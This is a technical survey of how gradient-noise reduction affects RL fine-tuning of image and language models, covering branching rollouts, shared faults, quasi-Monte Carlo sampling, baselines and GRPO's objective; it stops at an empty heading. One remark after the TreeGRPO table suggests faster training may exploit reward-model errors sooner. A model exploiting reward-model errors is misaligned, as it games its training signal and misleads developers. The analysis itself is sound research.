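Rollouts can share early steps as well as their starting noise. *BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates 16 images from one noisy image. At each of four early steps, every image splits into two, which then develop separately. Computing the shared steps only once reduces the average number of network evaluations per image from 20 to 13.7 and the time per training iteration from 698 to 493 seconds.

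At a split, child $b$ receives the noise

$$\xi_b=\frac{\xi_0+s\,\eta_b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

where the children share the Gaussian draw $\xi_0$ and each has its own draw $\eta_b$. Each $\xi_b$ is still a standard Gaussian, so every finished image has the same distribution as an ordinary rollout. The noises of two children have a correlation of $1/(1+s^2)$.

Li and colleagues tried correlations of 0.5, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.015. Reward grew slowly at the two highest values, 0.06 worked best, and 0.015 made early training unstable. The lower correlation doesn't easily explain the instability, because children at 0.06 are almost as independent as children at 0.015. The published settings list a single random seed, so chance is a plausible explanation.

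Branching mainly saves time. When both methods used shared starting noise, BranchGRPO without further changes scored 0.363 on HPS and 1.603 on ImageReward, while DanceGRPO scored 0.360 and 1.612. The best variant of BranchGRPO, which skips some of the gradient computation, reached 0.369 on HPS, 2.5% above DanceGRPO. The "up to 16%" in the abstract is closer to the gain over the untrained model.

A tree can also show which steps caused a difference in reward. If two images share their first nine steps, the difference in their rewards must come from later steps. BranchGRPO uses only part of this information, because it compares each branch with all the branches at the same depth. The advantages for later steps therefore still include noise from the early ones. Suppose one early branch leads to final rewards of 9 and 7, and the other to 3 and 1. The overall mean is 5, so the final branch with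 a reward of 3 gets an advantage of −2 before scaling, although it scored higher than its sibling. Measured against the siblings' mean of 2, its advantage would be +1.

*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) uses a similar tree with three children at each of three steps, for 27 images. It values a step by averaging the results of the step's children, weighted by their probabilities. Ding and Ye call this Rao–Blackwellisation, but that is wrong because the policy already samples likely children more often, so weighting counts their probability twice. Suppose a step has two possible outcomes, success with probability 0.9 and failure with probability 0.1. With two sampled children, the weighted estimate of the success rate averages 0.97, while a plain average would be unbiased. BranchGRPO offers both kinds of average, and the choice made little difference to its final scores (0.363 on HPS with weights,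 0.361 without).

The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPS alone.

| | HPS (training reward) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.273 | 0.887 | 5.95 | 0.400 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.356 | 1.367 | 6.31 | 0.377 | 173.5 |
| TreeGRPO | 0.374 | 1.329 | 6.51 | 0.370 | 72.0 |

TreeGRPO was 2.4 times as fast per iteration as DanceGRPO and achieved a higher training reward, but it did worse on two of the three scores that it did not train on. Both methods lowered the CLIP score, TreeGRPO by more. A method that raises the training reward faster may start exploiting the reward model's errors sooner.

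### Language agents with shared faults

Sakib tested shared randomness on a language agent and measured the gradient noise and the learning. The agent, Qwen3.5-2B, handled customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. In one condition, a quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault, such as an error, an outage or out-of-date data. In the other, the tools worked but the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. Sakib trained three pairs of runs in each condition, with shared randomness in one run of each pair and separate randomness in the other.

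Sakib ties each fault to the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times the agent has tried that combination. Two rollouts that both try to cancel the same order for the first time therefore get the same fault, even if one agent made more calls beforehand. If faults were tied to the call number, the same fault would hit unrelated actions, because two agents soon make different calls in a different order. The fault does not depend on free text, so an agent cannot avoid an outage by rewording its request.

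The luck share at the start of training was 33–38% in the condition with tool faults. Sakib had to redesign the simulator to get it that high. The first version had a luck share of only 3%, so sharing randomness between rollouts would have cancelled almost no noise.

The table gives the true success rates, which exclude grading errors. "During training" is an average over six evaluations.

| | Shared | Separate | Difference for each pair of runs (points) |
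|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, during training | 62.9% | 59.2% | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 |
| Tool faults, final test | 66.8% | 61.8% | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 |
| Grading errors, during training | 86.4% | 86.2% | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Grading errors, final test | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |

Sakib had registered the criteria on 8 September 2026, after one pilot run but before the other training runs. Sharing had to raise average success during training by at least 3 points, with a positive difference in every pair. It missed this target in both conditions. The 95% interval for the mean difference is −0.4 to +7.8 points for tool faults and −2.9 to +3.3 for grading errors. The final test under tool faults is more encouraging, but there were only three pairs. When Sakib repeated one run with shared grading errors on different hardware, its average success changed by 5 points, more than the mean effect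 of sharing in either condition.

The gradient measurements were much clearer. Sakib froze the policy at eight points from two of the runs with shared faults and compared the gradient's variance with and without sharing, using the group mean as the baseline. Sharing lowered the variance by 21–30% for grading errors and by 40–63% for tool faults. The left side of the condition for grading errors was only about a fifth to a quarter of the right side, so the one-parameter example is a poor guide to this model. With a weighted and normalised gradient closer to the one used in training, sharing still lowered the variance in 15 of 16 comparisons.

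This reduction did not reliably produce faster learning. In one of the two measured runs, sharing lowered the gradient variance by at least 40% at every point measured, but that run belonged to the pair in which sharing had a slight disadvantage during training. Sakib states that the measurements do not establish that lower variance caused the differences in learning. None of the measured policies came from the runs with grading errors.

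Groups with identical rewards may be part of the explanation. Under tool faults, they made up 52–54% of the groups with shared randomness, compared with about 13% of those with separate randomness. A severe enough fault makes every rollout in a group that shares it fail, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Some of the additional reward differences in the groups with separate randomness were due only to chance, but Sakib's counts don't show how many.

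### Spreading the policy's own choices

For the policy's own choices, the opposite kind of coupling can be useful, because eight independent rollouts often repeat the same popular answer. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the rollouts out with quasi-Monte Carlo, a family of methods that replaces independent random numbers with more evenly spaced ones.

Their main samplers extend inverse-transform sampling from single tokens to whole answers, using one uniform random number $u$ for each answer. The possible first tokens divide the interval from 0 to 1, the possible second tokens divide each piece, and so on, until every complete answer has its own piece. For a group of eight, the lattice version spaces eight values of $u$ equally and shifts them all by one random amount. The stratified version draws one value at random from each eighth of the interval. Each value is uniform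 on its own, so each rollout is an exact sample from the policy. The code can still generate all eight in parallel.

Suppose the points in the unit interval that produce correct answers to a problem form a single stretch of length 1/8. Eight rollouts from independent points include a correct answer 66% of the time, while eight from evenly spaced points always do. The gain is smaller if the correct answers are scattered across the interval. On four reasoning tasks, evenly spaced points matched independent sampling's chance of at least one correct answer with 25–47% fewer samples.

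Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on mazes and Sudoku with GRPO. Spreading the rollouts left fewer groups with identical rewards, and the policy reached the same accuracy in half as many steps. They had first removed problems that the initial model never solved in 32 attempts or solved more than 12.5% of the time, leaving those where spreading helps most. The tasks also had short answers that a program could check. A learned reward model rarely gives identical rewards, so spreading has fewer such groups to remove in preference training.

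Spreading out the rollouts introduces some bias, because the leave-one-out baseline relies on the rollouts being independent. In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 11, two evenly spaced rollouts always include one of each response. The gradient estimate is then always 0.5, which has no noise but is twice the exact gradient of 0.25.

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the correct answers form one stretch, two evenly spaced rollouts multiply the average gradient by $1/\max(p,1-p)$. This factor is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 1.1 for one it solves 90% of the time, so training gives more weight to uncertain prompts. Changing the learning rate could correct for a constant factor, but not for one that varies between prompts.

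Reweighting the pairs of rollouts would remove the bias in principle, but some pairs never occur under the lattice, so they can't be reweighted. Li and colleagues found that the stratified version trained better than the lattice, although the lattice covers the possible answers more evenly. They suspect the lattice's larger bias outweighed its better coverage.

QuasiMoTTo and shared faults act on different random numbers, so an agent could use both. The rollouts in a group would face the same faults, while the policy's responses to them would spread out.

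### The cost in exploration

Rollouts that share a random draw or an opening cannot explore the alternatives to it. BranchGRPO provides some direct evidence that this can hurt training. When Li and colleagues moved the four splits to later denoising steps, so that the images had more in common, the policy's reward was lower.

In TreeGRPO, by contrast, more sharing went with a higher training reward. With 16 images per prompt, one tree with four two-way splits scored 0.354 on HPS, the training reward. Two trees with three two-way splits each, whose images shared less, scored 0.338 in almost the same time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the deeper tree also trained one more denoising step.

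Sharing faults between rollouts could make an agent good only at the situations it has met. Sakib tested this with two kinds of fault that never occurred in training. The agents trained with shared randomness did 2.3 points better on these faults than the others. The lower end of the 90% interval was −0.4 points, so any loss was probably small.

Sharing starting noise between rollouts may reduce the variety of generated images. Li and colleagues compared 4,096 images from BranchGRPO with as many from DanceGRPO and found nearly the same distribution. Since both methods share their starting noise, this comparison provides little evidence about how sharing affects variety. Xue and colleagues show that different random seeds tend to produce similar images after DanceGRPO training, but they do not show whether separate starting noise would have preserved more variety.

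The right amount of sharing may also depend on the model. *TreeAdv*, which presents a tree-based method for language models, found that base models and instruction-tuned models work best with different amounts.

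## Why an unbiased, less noisy gradient can still lead to a different policy

Many of the techniques described so far keep the average gradient the same and reduce only the random error around it. They can still change what a policy learns, as well as how fast it learns, because fine-tuning doesn't meet the assumptions that would rule this out. In some small problems, two gradient estimators with the same mean and the same variance lead to different policies.

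### The argument that variance affects only speed

Suppose training takes a step of size $\alpha$ along an unbiased estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient $g$, and the slope of the objective $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from the standard bound on the progress of one step:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})]-J(\theta_t)\;\ge\;\Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\hat g).$$

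The first term is the progress that an exact gradient would guarantee, and the second is a penalty for noise. Halving a small $\alpha$ roughly halves the progress but quarters the penalty, so noise hardly matters if the steps are small enough. On this view, the only drawback of variance is that training needs more steps.

Concluding from this bound that training ends at the same policy requires four premises. The average update must be the same with and without the noise. The steps must be small enough for the parameters to follow that average. Training must run until it converges. There must be only one policy it can converge to.

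### Noise can change the average update

An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee an unbiased update, because the optimiser transforms the gradient before applying it. The simplest case is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Suppose an estimate is +9 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, so that it averages +1. Clipping to a length of 1 turns +9 into +1, so the average update becomes −0.6, which has the wrong sign. An estimator that always returned +1 would pass through clipping unchanged.

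Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If two parameters both have a mean gradient of 1, but the first gradient has no noise and the second has noise with a standard deviation of 10, Adam moves the first parameter about ten times as far on average. Removing the noise from the second gradient therefore changes the direction of the average update.

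The effect also depends on Adam's settings. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, study $\beta_2$, which controls how long past squared gradients influence Adam's updates. They predict that raising $\beta_2$ steers training towards sharp regions, where small parameter changes raise the loss a lot, when batches are large, and away from them when batches are small and noisy. Their language-model experiments support this prediction, so a value of $\beta_2$ that works well with noisy gradients may work poorly once the noise is reduced.

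Baselines can also change the average update. They are harmless only if the rollouts come from the current policy, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show. If training reuses rollouts from an older policy $\mu$ without reweighting them, subtracting a baseline $b$ adds

$$b\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

to the average gradient. A positive baseline then pushes the policy away from the one that wrote the rollouts, and a negative one pulls it back. With rewards of 1 and −1, for example, a baseline of 0.5 gives successes a weight of 0.5 and failures a weight of −1.5. In experiments on mathematics problems, Le Roux and colleagues found that this rebalancing was critical to performance.

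### Finite steps and early stopping

Over $N$ steps with step size $\alpha$, independent gradient errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ move the parameters by about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt N$, while the systematic movement grows like $\alpha N$. Taking a hundred times as many steps, each a hundred times smaller, keeps the systematic movement the same and makes the random movement ten times smaller. Developers rarely do this in fine-tuning because they want as few steps as possible.

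*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, the average position over many runs exactly follows the noiseless path at every step. Individual runs still scatter around that path, and a developer usually releases the model from a single run.

When training stops early, its speed affects the final policy even without this scatter. Suppose a policy learns two preferences independently, one ten times as fast as the other, and the remaining error in each decays exponentially. When it has learned 99% of the fast one, it has learned 39% of the slow one. If lower variance allows a learning rate twice as high, the same number of steps brings the slow one to 63%, while the fast one can hardly improve. Both runs follow the same path but stop at different points, so the finished policies balance the two preferences differently.

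### Committal behaviour

In RLHF the policy generates its own training data, so a random error in one step changes which responses it samples next. If the baseline is below every reward, the policy becomes more likely to repeat any response it samples, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline usually makes the sampled response less likely, so the policy keeps trying alternatives.

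The simplest example has two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and uses the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to its effect on the policy's probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the better response, the logit of $p$ changes by $\alpha(1-b)/p$ when the policy samples that response and by $\alpha b/(1-p)$ when it samples the worse one. The expected change is $\alpha$ for every baseline $b$.

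The table shows how $p$ changes during training when $\alpha=0.5$. The values for a baseline of −1 are for an unlucky run in which the policy samples the worse response every time. With the minimum-variance baseline, $b=1-p$, both responses produce the same update.

| Samples so far | $p$ with baseline −1, worse response each time | $p$ with baseline $1-p$, either response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
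| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 73% |
| 3 | 9% | 82% |
| 4 | 6% | 88% |

With the baseline of −1, each time the policy samples the worse response, it becomes more likely to sample it again, and it has about a 24% chance of never sampling the better one. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 steps with this baseline at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse response in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

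The baseline of −1 also gives a higher variance, so this example alone doesn't separate the two explanations. Another experiment compared two baselines that produce equally noisy gradients, $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$, where $b^*$ is the minimum-variance baseline. There were three responses, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best one only 0.6% of the time. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the fifteen runs settled on the second-best response. With the higher baseline, all fifteen reached the best response, though sometimes more slowly.

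The same pattern appeared in a simulated maze of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room. Agents with lower baselines lost variety in their actions sooner and tended to get stuck. With a baseline of $b^*-1$, they ended up reaching no goal. A baseline of $b^*+1$ gives the same gradient variance as $b^*-1$ at any given policy. Agents with higher baselines still tended to earn more reward, although they never became fully optimal.

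### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

Some of the runs with $b^*$ also ended at the second-best response. Chung and colleagues prove that, in this three-response problem, the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leading to a suboptimal policy, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the best policy with probability 1.

For the natural policy gradient, $b^*$ is an average of the rewards weighted by one over each response's probability, so rare responses dominate it. If the policy gives the best response a probability of 10%, the second-best 85% and the worst 5%, $b^*$ is about 0.35. The second-best response has a reward of 0.7, well above this baseline, so it becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it. With $\alpha=0.5$, the policy has a 61% chance of sampling it four times in a row, and those four updates cut the probability of the best response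 from 10% to 5%.

A baseline of 0.85 has more than twice the variance at this policy. But it lies between the two highest rewards, so sampling the second-best response makes that response less likely. With this baseline, the same four samples raise the probability of the best response from 10% to 13%. Chung and colleagues conclude that a good baseline gives the right sign to good and bad outcomes, and doubt that minimising variance is a meaningful goal.

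The danger is much smaller with the ordinary policy gradient. For the same three probabilities, its minimum-variance baseline is 0.66, just below the second-best reward, and a response with a probability of 85% has a short log-probability gradient. The mean reward, which RLOO and GRPO approximate, is about 0.70. It tends to exceed $b^*$ as training proceeds, as with the policy that answers correctly 90% of the time, so these methods tend to be non-committal. The Optimal Token Baseline is designed to be closer to $b^*$ and may lose some of this protection, although its training runs were the most stable in the published comparison.

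### How fast a policy commits

Mean-reward baselines also help in cases where lower variance cannot be the reason. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that the variance of the natural policy gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without this baseline. Yet the policy reaches the best response with probability 1 when the baseline is used, whereas without it the policy can get stuck on a worse response forever if rewards are positive.

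They attribute the difference to how aggressively the policy commits to the responses it samples. Suppose it keeps sampling one response, and let $\delta_t$ be the probability of choosing any other at step $t$. If $\delta_t=1/(t+1)$, the chance of choosing no other response in the first 99 steps is 1%, and it goes to zero as training continues. If $\delta_t=1/(t+1)^2$, the policy has a 50% chance of never trying another response. A decline of about $1/t$ is therefore the fastest at which the policy is still certain to try another response eventually.

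Without a baseline, $\delta_t$ shrinks exponentially, which is far too fast. With the mean reward as the baseline, the advantage of the repeated response shrinks along with $\delta_t$, because the mean approaches that response's reward. As a result, $\delta_t$ shrinks no faster than about $1/t$.

Ordinary policy gradient updates are also damped, because the gradient of a response's log-probability shrinks as the response becomes more likely. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the ordinary policy gradient reaches the best response without variance reduction if the constant step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size, assuming that no two responses have the same mean reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar result for a policy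 whose logits depend linearly on given features.

These guarantees count against the idea that committal behaviour permanently traps ordinary RLHF, but escaping can take a very long time. In one simulation by Mei and colleagues, the policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best of 20 responses and took about 8 million updates to escape, even with the mean-reward baseline. Fine-tuning would have ended long before then, and chance early in training would have decided the result.

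The failure theorems concern natural policy gradients on problems with a few possible responses, and neither condition holds for language models. Adam makes the comparison harder because it enlarges small gradients, which may weaken the slowdown that protects the ordinary policy gradient. But training on many prompts with several rollouts each averages out much of the luck that traps a policy in these examples. How often a large model commits to a response too early for this reason is an open question.

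### Many equally good solutions

In theory, the RLHF objective has a unique best policy for a given reward and a positive $\beta$. But when a neural network is trained on a limited set of prompts or pairs, many parameter settings fit the training data almost equally well. Gradient noise can influence which one training finds, an effect known as implicit regularisation.

Small-batch training with step size $\eta$ behaves approximately as if it were minimising a modified loss,

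$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\Big(\|g\|^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\Big).$$

At a minimum of the original loss, $g$ is zero and only the variance remains. Training therefore favours solutions where the gradient estimates fluctuate least, and a sampling scheme that removes the fluctuations also removes this preference. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give an exact solution for a network with several linear layers, whose loss has infinitely many minima. Noisy training selects the flattest minimum if the label noise is equal in every output dimension, but a sharper one if it isn't.

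However, all the minima in that network produce the same outputs on the training inputs. The result shows that noise can affect which parameters training reaches, which may affect how the model responds to further training, but it doesn't show that noise changes what the model does. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives a case where predictions can differ, using linear classifiers on data they can label perfectly. Full-batch Adam always converges to a classifier that maximises a particular margin around the decision boundary, while mini-batch Adam can converge to a different one, depending on the data. DPO uses the same logistic loss, and a large policy can often rank every pair in a small dataset correctly, so the policy's behaviour on new prompts might depend on the noise in a similar way.

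The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Vyas and colleagues, who trained image classifiers and a small GPT-2 language model with different batch sizes. Noisier runs often ended with a better solution when training made many passes over the same data. This advantage disappeared in single-pass training, where less noisy runs did better after any given number of steps. When they increased the batch size partway through a noisy single-pass run, its loss soon followed the curve of a run that had been less noisy from the start, and the two resulting models computed similar functions. Vyas and colleagues describe noisy runs as following the same "golden path" as noiseless ones.

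Preference training falls between these cases. Some DPO runs use one epoch and others two or three. RLHF trains on fresh rollouts from the policy, but the golden-path experiments drew their data from a fixed source, so those experiments could not show how a policy's early errors change its later data.

Optimisers designed to reduce variance have also had disappointing results in deep learning. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (2018) found that simple applications of SVRG failed on deep image classifiers. But SVRG may not have reduced the variance, so this is limited evidence that lower variance doesn't help. Its control variate has a coefficient of 1, which becomes too large as the parameters move away from the snapshot. *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller coefficient that declined during training, and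 consistently lowered the training loss on several image datasets. However, a lower training loss doesn't show whether the network found a different kind of solution.

### Differences between seeds

If noise affects what a policy learns, runs that differ only in their random seed should end up with different preferences. Average scores can hide these differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two runs that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions. The paper studies ordinary fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks rather than preference-based fine-tuning.

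*CaveBench* (2026) measures physical reasoning rather than preferences, but it contains an example from preference training. Two runs of SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on questions about four events. Two KTO runs scored the same on questions about six events, but they scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions, a difference of 13 answers out of 200.

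In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three language models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of Democrats and Republicans in different proportions, then measured how often each model sided with the Democrats when it took one of the two sides. With three seeds per condition, the typical standard deviation of this share was 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points when DPO followed supervised training, and 2.5 to 6.4 points when GRPO did. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO may vary more because it samples responses during training, which fits the idea that rollout noise affects the final policy. But the two methods also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Every seed reproduced the main finding, that training exaggerated whichever side was in the majority. Because the share is averaged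 over questions, its standard deviation doesn't show how often two runs answered the same question differently.

In reinforcement learning with other rewards, the amount of variation between runs differs across studies. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a behavioural measure used to study faithful reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same accuracy reward. The differences between runs were larger than those between the two reward objectives. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical RLOO runs differed by only about 2 points in average benchmark score, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks appeared to come from the evaluation.

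Reward models trained under identical conditions can also disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten this way and measured how much they disagreed about the reward gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. On a reward scale of 1 to 20, the variance of the gap averaged 2.37 for chat (a standard deviation of about 1.5) and 0.09 for reasoning. Even a noiseless policy-gradient estimator would follow whichever of these reward models the developer trained.

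The sentiment experiment by Amini and colleagues compared a noisy KL estimator with a less noisy one while keeping the objective fixed, which none of these seed studies did. Its five runs with the less noisy estimator were more alike in reward and divergence. A direct test would be to train many policies with each estimator and count how often two policies trained with the same estimator prefer different answers to the same prompt.

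## Noise reductions that change the objective

The sentiment experiment could isolate the effect of noise because its two KL estimators had the same average gradient. Many other methods for stabilizing training change the average gradient as well as the noise, so a change in which responses the policy makes more likely may come from a new objective instead of from lower variance.

Comparing the average update with and without a noise reduction, for a fixed policy, shows whether it changes the objective. If the two updates differ only by a factor that is the same for every prompt and response, a different learning rate makes up the difference. Any other difference means the objective has changed. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes policy-gradient methods from REINFORCE to GRPO as optimising the same objective, expected reward,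 but GRPO in its original form fails this test.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Original GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which puts the updates from different prompts on a similar scale. Suppose each rollout either passes (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), and the policy passes with probability $p$ on a given prompt. The ordinary policy gradient for that prompt is $\nabla_\theta p$. The rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with large groups the division gives

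$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, this division multiplies the prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

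This can change whether a trade-off between prompts counts as an improvement. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 5% to 7% on one prompt and lowers it from 50% to 47% on another. The average success rate falls, but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective less when groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for any group size. A group of $G$ rollouts with $k$ passes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In groups of two or three, this is the same for every group with mixed results, so the division is only a constant factor and leaves the objective unchanged. In groups of eight, the average multiplier is about 1.9 at a success rate of $p=0.5$ and 2.5 at $p=0.05$. Bay and Yearick also simulated training with groups of eight,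 taking the initial success rates from a large set of mathematics problems. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient with the division and 14.3% without it.

Davis and Recht note that a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under any increasing function of $p$. The choice of function matters when prompts compete for the same parameters, or when a KL penalty or early stopping keeps the policy from reaching that optimum. Preference training usually meets at least one of these conditions.

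### Close preferences treated like clear ones

With a learned reward, the division also discards the strength of a preference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with fixed rewards. The standard deviation is then proportional to the gap between the rewards, so dividing by it cancels the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out where training ends up in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* If A has the higher reward and groups are large, the final probability of A is

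$$\pi(A)=\frac{2\beta^2\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)+1+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(A))}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

The rewards do not appear in this formula. Only their order counts.

The table applies their results with $\beta=1$, a reference model that chooses A and B equally often, and rewards that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Annotators who prefer A | Final probability of A, RLHF | GRPO without the division | GRPO |
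|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 85% |

RLHF reproduces the annotators' split at this $\beta$, while GRPO treats a near tie and a strong majority alike. The third column keeps GRPO's swapped KL penalty, so the last two columns differ only because of the division. At $\beta=0.04$, a common default, GRPO would give A a probability above 99.9% even if only 51% of annotators preferred it, while RLHF would give it 73%.

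With more than two answers, the division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt but not their overall scale. A prompt whose answers people find almost equally good can therefore change the policy as much as one with a clear best answer. When the division enlarges small gaps, it also enlarges any small errors in the reward model.

Disagreement between annotators has a different effect if each rollout gets a pass or fail from a new annotator. The success rate $p$ is then the average approval rate, and prompts with evenly split approval get the smallest multiplier.

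Vojnovic and Yun also point out that dividing the reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, so the KL penalty weakens as the policy becomes more certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, each round of training sets the odds of success to the reference model's odds times $e^{1/(\beta\sigma)}$. With $\beta=1$ and a current success rate of 50%, this factor is 7.4, compared with 2.7 without the division.

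### Predictions pushed to the extremes

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards sometimes moves the optimum, even for a fully flexible policy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. All rollouts in a group faced the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their rewards depended on that outcome.

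Suppose the true rate of "yes" is $p$ and the rollouts all predict values close to $q$. Without the division, the average push on $q$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when $q=p$. The spread of the rewards is proportional to $1/q$ when the outcome is "yes" and to $1/(1-q)$ when it is "no". Dividing by it cancels both denominators and leaves $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, so $q$ keeps rising towards 1.

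The experiments match this calculation. On simulated data, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest available value. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict gene experiment results, the average calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy at guessing "yes" or "no" was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%. By the same reasoning, a model trained to predict how many people will prefer an answer could report 99% for a 60–40 split. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, shows that the distortion can also flatten predictions or shift probability between outcomes.

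### Rewards that depend on the other rollouts

Even subtracting the group mean can change the objective when each rollout affects the rewards of the others, because those rewards are then no longer a baseline independent of it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards, which are used to encourage variety or to match the spread of opinion in a population.

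Suppose 60% of a population gives answer A and 40% gives answer B, and training should reproduce that split. Each rollout earns twice the population share of its answer, minus 1 if the other rollout in its group of two gave the same answer. The correct gradient leads to 60% A. But the deduction always applies equally to both rollouts, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. The remaining reward favours A whenever the answers differ, and the policy ends at 100% A. Groups of eight would end at 73% A, and no group size would bring the share of A below 70%.

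Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from international opinion surveys, using groups of two rollouts. GRPO without the division collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward and uses a baseline that does not depend on that rollout. It reduced the error to 0.08.

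### Dropping groups with equal rewards

A group whose responses all receive the same reward has no reward gradient. With pass/fail rewards, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate and $G$ is the group size. For a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight, the probability is 66%. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

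Replacing groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail can change the objective, depending on how the replacements are drawn. If they come from new prompts chosen at random, every prompt's average contribution grows by the same factor, so the objective at a given policy stays the same. If rollouts are instead redrawn for the same prompt until the results are mixed, hard prompts gain weight. With groups of eight, redrawing multiplies a prompt's average gradient by 3.0 when its success rate is $p=0.05$, and by 1.01 when $p=0.5$.

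If the loss includes a KL penalty, dropping a group also drops its penalty, which changes the objective even when replacements are drawn at random. Learned rewards rarely tie, so a filter on them has to discard groups whose rewards differ by less than some threshold. Those groups have small but nonzero gradients, so discarding them also changes the objective, as does selecting DPO prompts by preference variance.

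*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. This is true within mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. A mixed group of eight has a mean of at least 0.125, so if the true success rate is 0.05, a success gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.95. But on such a prompt, successes are also more common in mixed groups than in rollouts generally. The two effects cancel over all groups, including those with no gradient, so the bias in individual advantages doesn't change the objective if advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation.

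### Clipping probability ratios

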